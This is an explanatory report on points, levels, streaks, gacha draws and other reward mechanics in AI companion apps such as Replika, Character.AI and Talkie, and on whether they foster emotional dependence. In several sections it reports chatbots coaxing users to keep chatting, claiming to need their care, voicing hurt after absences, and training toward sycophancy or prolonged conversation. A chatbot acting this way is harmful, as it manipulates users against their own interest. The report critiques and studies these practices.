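# Levels, Streaks and Other Reward Mechanics in Conversational AI Products, and the Risk of Dependence

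## What reward mechanics are and why chatbot makers use them

Reward mechanics are features that give people something for using a product, such as points, levels, daily gifts, badges, random prizes, or warm words from a character on the screen. Makers of conversational AI products have adopted many of them from video games and social media, especially in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or character with whom users have an ongoing relationship. Replika, Character.AI and Talkie are among the best known. The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). Critics worry that rewards for talking to a chatbot could feed emotional dependence, which means relying on it for emotional needs to the point that stopping causes distress or use displaces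 other parts of life.

### A week in a companion app

The following week is invented, but each part of it has a counterpart in products on the market.

On Monday a user opens the app for the first time, designs a character and receives a gift of 50 coins. The gift grows by ten coins for each consecutive day the user returns. Every message to the character adds a few points to a bar at the top of the screen. On Thursday the bar fills, the character reaches a new level, and a more affectionate style of conversation unlocks. The user skips Friday, and that evening the app sends a notification in the character's name asking whether everything is all right. On Saturday the gift is back to 50 coins, and a banner offers a random draw of outfits for 350. The user has 310, and can either buy the missing 40 for a little real money or come back on Sunday, when the next gift will cover the difference.

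Makers of such apps closely track engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use the product, whether in minutes, messages, sessions or days of use. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set period. Zhu's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* reports that about 60% of new players of her own studio's game, Bside, return after one day and 25% after seven, compared with benchmarks of roughly 26% and 11–13% for mobile apps in general.

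The bar and the levels are progress mechanics, features that record use as progress towards something. They follow a reward schedule, the rule that determines which actions earn a reward and when. The login gift follows a predictable schedule, while the outfit draw follows a variable one because the user cannot know how many draws it will take to get the wanted outfit. Players call this kind of draw gacha, a paid or earned random draw for items of differing rarity. The growing gift depends on a streak, a count of consecutive days of use that resets when the user misses a day.

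The coins are an in-app currency, virtual money that users earn or buy and spend inside the app. Rauh and colleagues point out that such currencies obscure how much real money a user has spent. They also leave users with "loose change", like the 310 coins in the example, which is worthless anywhere else and so gives them a small reason to return.

Friday's missed visit illustrates what Zagal, Björk and Lewis called "playing by appointment" in their 2013 paper, *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*. Their example was the farming game FarmVille, where crops ripen after a fixed number of real hours. They considered this a problem only if ripe crops wither when they aren't harvested in time, because players must then arrange their day around the game. They made an exception for appointments that players can miss and still progress, such as Pokémon that appear only at night. By this test, a bonus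 for logging in is fairly mild, while a streak that resets is much closer to a withering crop.

Whether any of this amounts to a dark pattern depends on the definition. Zagal and colleagues define a dark pattern in a game as something the creator uses on purpose to cause negative experiences, against the players' best interests and without their consent. They don't count gambling as one, because the gambler has presumably made an informed choice. Rauh and colleagues adopt a broader definition from earlier work on interfaces, which covers any interface that shapes choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this. The broader definition suits chatbots better because outsiders can rarely prove what a company intended, and a language model can produce manipulative text that no designer wrote.

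### What time in the app earns, and what it costs

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Few companies publish how much comes from each source. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, is an exception because it had to disclose its finances to list its shares in Hong Kong. It runs Talkie abroad and its sister app Xingye in China. From January to September 2025, the two apps averaged about 20 million monthly active users, counted mostly by device. Only 1.39 million users paid anything during those nine months, and they spent about $5 each.

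Of the $18.8 million that Talkie and Xingye brought in over the period, MiniMax attributes $11.2 million to advertising, $6.6 million to subscriptions and $1.0 million to top-ups, the credits that users buy to spend on virtual items. The company books advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad, so a user who never pays brings in revenue only while using the app.

The other two sources of revenue depend less directly on time spent in the app. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes a day as for three hours, so the maker gains from renewals rather than extra hours, although people who use an app daily presumably have more reason to renew. Purchases depend on users wanting things inside the app, and the maker can put offers where users already go out of habit. Linky, a companion app that Rauh and colleagues examined, put its daily gift of currency on the subscription screen,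 so users had to see the prices to collect it.

The cost of inference, the computing needed to produce each reply, weakens the case for encouraging heavy use. Every message adds to a chatbot maker's costs, whereas another hour of play costs the maker of an ordinary mobile game almost nothing. Inference made up 92.7% of MiniMax's cost of sales in the first nine months of 2025, and its consumer products had a gross margin of 4.7%, compared with 69.4% for its services to businesses. The consumer figure includes a video generator, so it is an imperfect guide to companion apps. The 2024 figures are a better guide because Talkie and Xingye supplied 89% of consumer revenue that year. MiniMax spent more on serving consumers in 2024 than it earned from them.

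Inference costs partly restrain makers from encouraging heavy use. Zhu describes chat as a feature whose cost grows with the engagement a maker wants to encourage. Her solution is to draw players back with cheaper features, such as a feed where the character posts about its day, which costs a fraction of what a conversation does. Points, levels and login gifts are cheaper still. Inference costs therefore give makers a reason to limit long conversations but very little reason to limit frequent visits, and they make interface rewards more attractive.

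The restraint is also weakening. MiniMax's consumer margin rose from −23.5% in the first nine months of 2024 to 4.7% a year later. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the year's 143% growth in consumer revenue mainly to "higher user engagement" and a greater willingness to pay, along with the spread of products such as the video generator.

According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, Character.AI's chief executive put average use at 80 minutes a day in 2025, close to YouTube's 84 and above Instagram's 70. The 80-minute figure is the company's own and predates its October 2025 decision to bar under-18s from its conversations.

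### Interface, conversation and training

A chatbot product can have rewards in three places, and the distinction matters because the evidence for each comes from a different source.

Reward mechanics are most visible in the interface, where anyone with a phone can document the coins, bars, badges and level numbers. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Paradot and Replika all have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

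A chatbot can also reward users through what it says, with no counter to record it, such as praise, declarations of affection, gratitude for a gift or pleading when the user wants to go. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The chatbots coaxed users into further conversation, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. Chen and Hiniker propose the name "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" for designs that exploit, for the product's benefit, people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. The study is good evidence that such behaviour occurs but not of how common it is, because they recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and by approaching people who had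 posted publicly about their companions.

Rewards are least visible in the training of the model, where the developer rewards the model instead of the user. The developer typically builds a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's possible replies. The developer then uses the scores to adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely, or to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate replies before the user sees one. If the score predicts whether the user will send another message, training will favour replies that end in a question or make leaving awkward, even if nobody at the company asked for that. If it predicts a thumbs-up, training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

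Companies disclose little about this. MiniMax says that M2-her, the model behind Talkie and Xingye, ranked first in a test of 100-turn dialogues. The choice of test suggests that MiniMax is building for long conversations, though a model can do well by staying coherent and in character, without having learned to prolong conversations.

In practice the three overlap. When a new level in the interface unlocks a more affectionate character, the reward is the character's words, which training has shaped. Even a plain chat window with no coins or levels may run on a model whose developer scored its replies by how long people stayed.

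### A reward-giver that talks

In a companion app, the character that greets the user with a gift also asks about their day and remembers the answer. KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom* describes a Talkie character that asked, during a chat about an upcoming holiday, whether the user had fulfilled their dream of going to Iceland. Neither a slot machine nor FarmVille, with its withering crops, talks with the user this way. On a social media feed, the likes and comments come from other people, and the platform decides what to show and when to send a notification.

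This changes how familiar mechanics work. A player who misses a day in a farming game loses some crops, whereas missing a day in a companion app can feel like neglecting someone. Rauh and colleagues count this as playing by appointment too, and found that apps without a daily gift still nudged users to return, for instance through characters that expressed worry after an absence. The character also becomes something to lose. Zhu, writing for other game designers, calls a character that the player has designed "loss-aversion with a face". Users may also find these mechanics harder to recognise as design. Chen and Hiniker draw on earlier research into social media, which found that users tended to experience the effort platforms asked of them as ordinary upkeep of their friendships.

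Zhu's data also give the best reason to doubt that conversation is the main thing that brings users back. In July 2026, 41% of Bside's monthly players never opened the chat. Players returned within the week more often after days when they took part in a story with their character than after days when they chatted. The difference was 5.4 percentage points, and stories came out ahead in all 24 daily groups. As Zhu acknowledges, this is a correlation, and the most committed players may be the ones who choose stories. Bside also deliberately keeps chat in the background, so its players are not typical of Replika's or Character.AI's users. Still, the data suggest that a character with a history and a feed can keep people coming back without much conversation, and that appearing to have a life may matter as much as talking.

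### How many people use chatbots for company

Survey estimates for American teenagers run from 12% to 72%, and most of that range comes from the wording of the question.

The high figure is from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, which surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. In Robb's presentation of the results, 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported this as using AI "for companionship". That overstates the result, because the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and counted tools like ChatGPT among them. A better figure from the same survey is the 33% who used companions for social interaction and relationships, though even that includes practising conversation.

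The low figure comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025 and asked about specific uses of chatbots. The most common uses were searching for information (57%) and schoolwork (54%), and 47% had used chatbots for fun. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In a Pew survey of February 2026, the share of American adults under 30 who get emotional support from chatbots was higher, at one in five.

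The largest recent source outside the United States is a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier on average, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to use the chatbot, using the chatbot made them lonelier, or something else caused both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

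People can use chatbots often without being strongly attached to them. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) summarises a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 young people. In that survey, 47% of teenagers used AI in their free time at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Overall figures like these can hide a small group of very heavy users, among whom one would expect to find dependence.

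Much of this companionship also comes from general assistants, which mostly lack coins and levels, so the percentages overstate how many people encounter these reward mechanics. The apps' own user numbers are a better guide. In 2025, Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and Talkie and Xingye combined had about the same number.

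## What experiments show about progress, streaks and uncertain rewards

Most of the reward mechanics in companion apps are much older than the apps. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested the ideas behind them on coffee drinkers, runners, students and pigeons. Their experiments are good evidence that small rewards can change how much people do something. They are much weaker evidence about dependence, because most were short and measured activity rather than harm.

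### Speeding up near the goal

The bar that fills as a user sends messages relies on the goal gradient, the tendency to work faster as a goal gets nearer. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed the idea in 1932 and then measured it in rats, which ran faster along a straight alley as they approached the food at the end.

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) looked for the same pattern in people at a university café. Customers collected one stamp per coffee on a card and got a free coffee after ten. The stamps had hidden serial numbers, so the researchers could date each purchase. Across 949 completed cards and roughly 10,000 coffees, the average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the start of a card to the end. The average card took 24.6 days to fill, and would have taken 29.4 at the customer's initial pace.

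People might also buy more coffee over time because they are forming a habit. To check this, the researchers paid 42 customers a flat $20 to carry a card that earned no free coffee. These customers slowed down as their cards filled. The researchers also followed 110 people who finished one card and started another. These people bought a coffee every 2.1 days just before earning the free one, but every 3.1 days at the start of the second card, and then they sped up again. If a growing habit had caused the faster buying, they would not have slowed down when they started the new card.

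This slowdown is a problem for makers of apps with levels, because a user who has just reached a new level has less reason to return than one who is a few messages short of it. Makers can reduce the slowdown by unlocking something new when the user reaches a level, which gives the user a reason to come back while the next progress bar is still nearly empty.

The café's main sample included only people who finished their cards. When Kivetz and colleagues bought 73 unfinished cards from other customers, they found no steady acceleration. Customers who sped up more on their first card were also more likely to start a second, but this is a correlation, and keen customers may do both. The goal gradient seems to affect people who already want the reward, and a progress bar may do little for someone who doesn't care about the next level.

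The same researchers also found this effect on a website that gave people a $25 Amazon voucher for rating 51 songs, at about four minutes a song. As users approached the voucher, they visited more often and rated more songs per visit. This is closer to using a chatbot than buying coffee is, because the users spent time at a screen, although they did so for a reward worth real money.

### Head starts

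Kivetz and colleagues argue that motivation depends on the proportion of the distance to a goal that remains. They write this as *d* = (*r* − *n*) / *r*, where *r* is the total number of stamps required and *n* is the number already on the card. An empty ten-stamp card has a *d* of 1. A twelve-stamp card with two free stamps has a *d* of 10/12, or about 0.83. A customer with either card still has to buy ten coffees, but one with the twelve-stamp card should feel further along.

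The researchers randomly gave each of 108 customers one of these two cards. Those with the twelve-stamp card bought their ten coffees in 12.7 days on average, compared with 15.6 days for the others. Both cards required ten purchases for the same reward, so a customer who weighed only costs and benefits would have bought coffee at the same pace with either card.

Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze tested the same idea at a car wash in *The Endowed Progress Effect* (2006). They gave loyalty cards to 300 customers. Half the cards required eight stamps and started empty, and the other half required ten and started with two. Of the customers with the head start, 34% earned the free wash, compared with 19% of the others. This showed that a head start can make people more likely to finish, as well as faster, as in the café experiment.

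Welcome gifts in companion apps look like head starts. The invented user in the previous section received 50 coins on the first day, in an app where a random draw of outfits cost 350. If the draw would have cost 350 without the gift, the coins brought the user closer to it. If the maker would otherwise have charged 300, the user gained only a feeling of progress, as with the two free stamps. Users cannot tell which is the case.

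### Streaks and loss aversion

A streak shows users their progress and resets it when they miss a step. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of how people behave when an app shows them an intact or a broken streak. In one, participants completed four strength exercises and logged the first three in an app. The app then told some of them that it had failed to log the fourth. The researchers' summary, *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* (INSEAD Knowledge), reports that 66% of those with an intact streak chose another strength exercise next, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Everyone knew they had done four exercises in a row, so the difference came entirely from what the app displayed.

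A further study compared visible streaks with no visible streak. Participants answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian in a language app. They were more likely to continue when the app highlighted an unbroken run of Portuguese, and less likely to when it highlighted a broken one. A streak can therefore drive users away as well as keep them, and most people will eventually miss a day.

The usual explanation for why streaks keep people coming back is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of their theory of how people choose under risk, and they later estimated that losses weigh roughly twice as much as gains. Streaks are an extreme case because the loss is also larger than the gain. On day 61, opening the app adds one day to the count, while staying away erases 60.

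In a somewhat different explanation, Silverman and Barasch argue that keeping the streak becomes a goal in its own right, separate from the person's original aim. This better explains what happens after a break. Loss aversion explains why people work to protect a streak, but once the streak is broken they have nothing left to protect, so it isn't obvious why they would do less than people who never saw a count. If keeping the streak had become a goal, losing it removes a reason to continue.

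The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for the break and weaker when they could repair it. Almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advert, to keep or restore a streak. INSEAD Knowledge therefore advises companies to avoid notifying people about broken streaks, to take some of the blame and to offer ways to repair them. It gives the example of Duolingo's "streak freeze", which learners buy with in-app currency before they miss a day.

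If a companion app character sounds hurt after a missed day, guilt may bring some users back. But the result about self-blame suggests that some will give up instead if the message convinces them that the lapse was their fault. The experiments can't show which reaction would be more common with a companion, because the participants had no relationship with the exercise app.

Barasch told the University of Colorado (2023) that streaks are a "win-win", because people who log their behaviour are usually pushing themselves to accomplish something, and the company earns money when they return. This view is reasonable for a fitness app but harder to apply to a companion app, where many users have no goal that another day of chatting would help them reach.

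Even streaks that people choose themselves can be harmful. Some runners with long daily streaks have kept running while injured to avoid breaking them, and several described something like grief when the streak ended. Others felt relief, and most of those who were physically able to run started a new streak.

The growing login gift resembles a reward scheme tested in *The motivating power of streaks* (Mehr, Silverman and colleagues, 2025). In six preregistered studies, the researchers paid people rising amounts for completing several work tasks in a row. According to the newsletter of the journal that published the paper (OBHDP, 2025), people did more work for the rising payments than for larger, steady ones. A product maker who copied this design could get more activity while spending less on rewards. However, the studies rewarded consecutive tasks, and using an app on consecutive days takes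 a different kind of persistence.

### Fixed and variable reward schedules

Much of the vocabulary for describing rewards comes from Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, who published *Schedules of Reinforcement* in 1957 after years of experiments on animals. In Skinner's early work, rats received a food pellet either for every press of a bar or for none. He then tried giving a pellet only for the first press after a minute had passed. He was amazed that the rats pressed more, according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's 2015 edition of the book.

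Ratio schedules give a reward after a certain number of actions, while interval schedules reward the first action after a period of time. Either kind can be fixed, meaning the requirement stays the same, or variable, meaning it changes unpredictably around an average. The table applies the four combinations to an imaginary app that gives coins for messages.

| Schedule | Rule | When the user earns coins | Typical response in animals |
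|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every fifth message | Messages 5, 10, 15 and 20 | Fast, with a short pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | Every fifth message on average | Messages 2, 9, 13 and 20 | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | First message after an hour | After waits of 60, 60 and 60 minutes | A pause, then faster as the hour runs out |
| Variable interval | First message after a wait that averages an hour | After waits of 20, 95 and 65 minutes | Slower but steady |

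According to a Texas Wesleyan University textbook, the pause under a fixed ratio depends on how many actions the next reward requires. The slowdown on the café's second cards resembles this pause. Under a fixed interval, the animal does little at first and works harder as the reward comes due, a pattern that Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement* describes as "scalloped". Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules* reports that Skinner's pigeons responded more under ratio schedules than interval schedules, and more steadily under variable schedules than fixed ones.

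Behaviour learned on a variable-ratio schedule is also slow to die out once the rewards stop, mainly because the animal has trouble telling that they have stopped. Under a fixed ratio of five, six actions in a row without a reward are a sign that something has changed. In a simple form of variable ratio, each action has a one-in-five chance of a reward. A run of ten actions with no reward then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the animal will have met such runs before, and each time, continuing eventually brought a reward. Even a run of 20 has a probability of about 1%.

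Gacha draws follow this pattern closely. A user who has made 20 draws without getting the outfit they want has learned almost nothing about whether to stop, and the next draw has the same chance as the first unless the maker has built in a guarantee. A daily login gift is closer to a fixed interval, so the common comparison between companion apps and slot machines fits gacha much better than login gifts. Some lawmakers have sought to ban gacha rewards from chatbots.

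Skinner's animals were hungry and worked for food, whereas users of a companion app earn coins to buy outfits. People can also read the rules. A pigeon on a fixed-interval schedule has to learn the delay by pecking, but a user who knows that the next gift arrives at midnight can leave the app alone until then. The schedules help describe a product and give some idea of what to expect from it, but the table alone is not enough to predict a user's behaviour.

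### Why an uncertain reward can beat a better one

Experiments on people give more direct evidence about uncertainty. In *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015) offered participants money to drink a large amount of water. According to Coglode's *Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, people had two minutes and were offered either a certain $2 or an uncertain reward of $1 or $2, decided by a coin toss. The uncertain offer was worth 50 cents less on average and could never pay more than the certain one. Yet 70% of people given the uncertain offer finished the water, compared with 43% of those given the certain one.

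The researchers found this effect only when people were paying attention to the process of earning the reward. When students were asked in advance what they would bid for chocolates, they offered about $2.40 for a bag that certainly held four truffles and $1.40 for a bag that held either two or four. In a live auction, bids were much higher for the uncertain bag. In *How Do You Get People To Work Harder?* (Vedantam, 2015), Fishbach explains that people who are planning think about what they will get, while people in the middle of an activity care about the experience. Someone who reads about gacha and thinks it is a waste of money could therefore still enjoy it in the app.

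The finding is not entirely secure. At least one later test, which measured how much people were willing to pay, found that uncertainty made them offer less. Vedantam doubts that the finding would hold for high stakes, since few people would enjoy an uncertain salary.

The water drinkers had one task and one reward, whereas a chatbot user sends a message or makes a draw, sees the result and decides whether to go again. Shen, Hsee and Talloen (2018), in *The Fun and Function of Uncertainty*, studied this kind of repetition at a running club in Hong Kong. They gave about half of the club's 82 new members five points for every lap of a track. The others drew a card after each lap for either three or five points. Each point was worth one Hong Kong dollar at a café.

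Over 15 days, members whose points were certain ran 7.45 laps on average, and those whose points were uncertain ran 13.93. The difference is large but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 12.6 laps. Laps also varied far more in the uncertain group (standard deviation 18.5, compared with 6.2). A small number of very keen runners probably produced much of the difference, and knowing more about them would help in assessing the risk of dependence.

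The uncertain points led members to run more laps per visit, which the club was rewarding, but had no detectable effect on how many days they came to the track. If the same holds in apps, random rewards for each message would lengthen conversations but do little for retention, and a maker who wanted more frequent visits would do better to reward visits.

According to Shen, Hsee and Talloen, people get a small pleasure from finding out the result, on top of whatever they win. If so, the effect should disappear when people have to wait to learn what they got, and the researchers' later experiments were consistent with that. Gacha draws involve little waiting, since they typically reveal the prize within seconds. The researchers also compared three ways of giving coupons for repeat purchases. As Singapore Management University describes it, one group always received 10 cents, another received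 either 5 or 10 at random, and a third received varying amounts but could see them beforehand. People in the random group bought the most, so variety alone doesn't explain the result.

Luo and Shen (2025), in *Incentive Designs with Uncertainty*, distinguish between adding chance to how many points an effort earns and adding it to what the points are worth at the end. A companion app can do both, for example by having a character award an unpredictable number of affection points for a compliment and then letting the user spend coins on a random draw. Most of the experiments above varied only one of these at a time.

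### When rewards weaken interest

Rewards can also make people less interested in an activity. In the standard experiment, participants do something enjoyable, such as a puzzle, and only some receive a reward. The researcher then leaves everyone alone with the puzzle and other things to do, and records how long they spend on the puzzle without a reward.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Rewards for doing an activity reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations. On a normal distribution, this would put the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Rewards for finishing the activity reduced that time by 0.36 standard deviations, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Self-reported interest fell less, by 0.15 with rewards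 for doing the activity and 0.17 with rewards for finishing it. Praise and other positive feedback raised the time people later spent on the activity by 0.33 and their reported interest by 0.31.

Deci and Ryan explain this pattern with self-determination theory, according to which people need to feel competent, connected to others, and that their actions are their own. An expected payment can make people feel that they are acting for the payment, which weakens their sense that they chose the activity. Praise can strengthen their sense of competence, but it can backfire if it sounds like pressure.

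Not everyone accepts the result. An earlier meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that rewards don't generally reduce interest. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) disputed this in a reply and defended their own findings. Part of the disagreement concerns boring tasks, which rewards may make more appealing because people have little interest in them to lose. The case for harm is strongest when people already enjoy the activity and expect a tangible reward.

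Chatting to a favourite character probably fits that description. Coins for each message are an expected reward for simply doing the activity, the type with the largest negative effect, so they may weaken users' interest in the conversation. The character's affectionate words are closer to positive feedback, although a character that praises everything gives users little information about their competence.

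It is unclear whether this would protect users. Someone who has lost interest in the conversation might find it easier to leave. But the experiments measured what people did after the rewards ended, and an app can keep giving them indefinitely. A user could keep collecting coins every day while enjoying the chats less and less, and the maker's engagement figures would still look good.

### From coffee cards to chatbots

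The results on progress bars probably carry over best to chatbots. The goal gradient appeared in coffee purchases and online song ratings, both real activities that people did over days or weeks, and a chatbot's level bar has the same structure. The findings on streaks came largely from simulated apps, but these closely resemble the screens that real users see.

The size of the effects is harder to predict. A free coffee or a few dollars has value outside the café or the laboratory, but a higher relationship level matters only to someone who cares about the character. To that person, it could matter far more than a coffee. These short experiments would overstate the effect if people get bored of collecting points after a month, but a short experiment would understate the effect of a streak, which becomes more painful to lose as it grows.

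There is much less evidence that heavier use leads to dependence. The researchers in the café study did not record anyone becoming distressed when the cards ran out, and running extra laps around a track is mostly good for people. The experiments show how a maker could get a willing user to do somewhat more, but not whether the extra use would displace sleep, work or friends.

None of these experiments randomly gave some chatbot users levels, points or streaks and withheld them from others. *Intrinsic motivation in virtual assistant interaction for fostering spontaneous interactions* describes an experiment in a closer setting, where researchers made a virtual assistant perform inconsistently to see how this affected people's motivation to keep interacting. They expected inconsistency to discourage people with high expectations of the assistant and encourage people with low ones. But they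 varied the assistant's competence and did not reward people for using it. Duolingo has tested changes to its streak on its users, but in a language course rather than a companion app.

Makers of companion apps decide which features each user sees, so they are well placed to run the missing experiment, and some may have done so privately. They could hide the level bar from a random tenth of new users for six months, compare how much the two groups chat, and ask both how they would feel about stopping.

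## Replika and Character.AI: points for chatting and a currency to keep chatting

Replika and Character.AI are two of the best-known companion apps. Replika gives users points for chatting, while Character.AI has a currency that free users reportedly have to spend to continue a long conversation.

### From messages to outfits

The American company Luka launched Replika in 2017. Users design a character and can talk to it for free. A subscription adds voice calls and lets them choose whether the character is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. It cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

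Replika users earn experience points, or XP, by chatting. According to Replika's help page *What is XP and how does it work?*, there is no daily limit, and the company invites people to "chat as much as you like". Users who earn enough points reach a new level and receive coins. Reaching level 3 earns 20 coins, for instance, and Replika increases the reward every ten levels. Users can spend the coins on clothes, furniture for the character's room, and changes to its looks, interests or personality. A new outfit or trait gives them a reason to go back to the character, and talking to it earns more points.

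Chatting earns the points, but Replika has something to sell at every step:

| Step | What every user gets | What paying adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sending messages | Experience points | Voice calls and a choice of relationship, for subscribers |
| Reaching a new level | Coins | Gems, a second currency, for subscribers |
| Opening the app each day | A daily reward, with a surprise on the seventh day in a row | Gems, for subscribers |
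| Shopping in the store | Anything their coins will buy | Gems for real money, which users can also convert into coins |

Coins buy most items, but Replika reserves some rare ones for gems. A user who has only coins can subscribe, buy gems or hope to earn some in the app. Rauh and colleagues' point that in-app currencies obscure real spending applies more strongly here, because a price in coins has to be converted twice to get a price in dollars.

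Replika also links levels to the relationship. It tells users that the character may try out many topics between levels 10 and 30, will know the user "noticeably better" by level 30, and is usually well established around level 50. Some of this is probably true, since a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more to draw on after thousands of messages. But the level measures how much the user has talked, and the character might still know a reserved user poorly at level 50. Presenting the level as a sign of closeness gives users who care about the character a reason to want the next one beyond the coins it brings.

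Replika gives users another reason to keep talking by promising that more interaction will make the character happier. According to eSafety's *Replika*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the character's mood also depends on how many gifts or coins the user gives. Someone who has been away or hasn't spent anything may therefore find the character less cheerful. This resembles the withering crops in FarmVille, although a mood can presumably recover.

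The daily reward puts less pressure on users than an open-ended streak. After seven consecutive days, the user gets a surprise from the store and the count restarts, so a user who misses a day loses at most six days of progress. This gives users little fear of loss, but also less reason to quit in frustration when they miss a day.

Replika later added quests, lists of tasks such as decorating the room, dressing the character up, exchanging photos, trying the diary and coaching features, and reaching new levels. Completing them earns users coins, gems and gifts hidden in "mysterious spheres". The tasks lead people to parts of the app they might not have tried, and some may require them to spend coins in the store to earn more. The spheres also make the rewards uncertain, as the card draws did for the Hong Kong runners, though Replika's quests reward a variety of tasks rather than one repeated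 action.

Replika's point counting has been more intrusive in some versions than in others. An App Store reviewer who had used Replika since 2018 complained that a box now appeared after every message to show the points it had earned. The number could drop from 20 to 1, which the reviewer thought misled users about what they had just said. If users treat points as a measure of how good their messages are, they may start writing whatever seems to score best. The release notes in Apptopia's *Replika* list a new setting from August 2024 that switches levels on or off, so users who dislike the counting can apparently disable it.

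Replika now promotes itself on the App Store with the idea that the right AI "doesn't keep you in" and helps people find their way forward. That is hard to reconcile with giving users points for every extra hour they chat.

### When Replika changed its characters

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children. Luka blocked the app in Italy and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. According to De Freitas and colleagues, characters that had previously played along began to answer sexual advances with "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original characters.

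De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and about 60 positive and 141 negative ones after it. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it. To check the software that had sorted the posts by emotion, two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65 of them, and in 40 the writer linked it to losing their Replika altogether.

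The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by one point, so the time of year doesn't explain the rise. But people who post on Reddit during a crisis are not typical of all users. The number of posts per day quadrupled, and upset users may have written more often than contented ones.

Some of the anger was also about money. The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the change and 321 after, about five times the number of posts that mentioned mental health problems. Some users had paid for a feature that disappeared without warning, and people would complain about that in any product.

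In one survey, researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever and to rate how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as to lose their favourite app, at 75 points for each. But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product in the survey, at 64 points, and only a pet scored higher, at 75. The researchers recruited participants through Replika's official channels with its chief executive's help, so the participants were probably among its keenest users.

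Posts on Reddit can't prove that the change caused the distress, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update to their own companion. Those who read that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together gave an average mourning score of 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among those whose companion stayed the same. The option to restore the old companion lowered the average after a cold update to 39. This suggests that Luka's reversal in March would have relieved some of the grief but left much of it, although people may not be good at predicting how they would feel.

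Even improvements can have this effect. In another experiment, people who imagined that their companion had become better at language scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for no change. The score rose to 40 when the improved companion could also hold conversations with thousands of other users and be in love with hundreds of them.

The evidence on investment comes mainly from subscriptions. In a further study, users with a greater investment in the app, measured by their subscription, mourned more when they felt their companion was no longer the same. They may have had more to lose, or people who were already more attached may have been more willing to pay. The main studies did not compare users by level or store purchases, so it is unclear whether users who had reached higher levels or bought more would grieve more.

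In 2023, users mostly mourned the way the character had treated them, which coins and clothes could not replace. Levels and purchases may matter more when users are deciding whether to leave, because they cannot take a level-50 character to a rival app. Those unhappy with the change had to stay with an altered companion or start again with a new one.

Replika advises users whose companion feels different after an update to keep chatting and reacting to its messages until it feels like itself again. That may well work for small changes, but it means the company's remedy for a problem caused by its own update is more use of the product.

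Changes to other chatbots have provoked similar reactions. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes later work by De Freitas and colleagues that includes the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5. It also describes a 2026 analysis of 30 disruptions on several companion platforms, which found that Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings immediately afterwards.

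### A complaint and a fine

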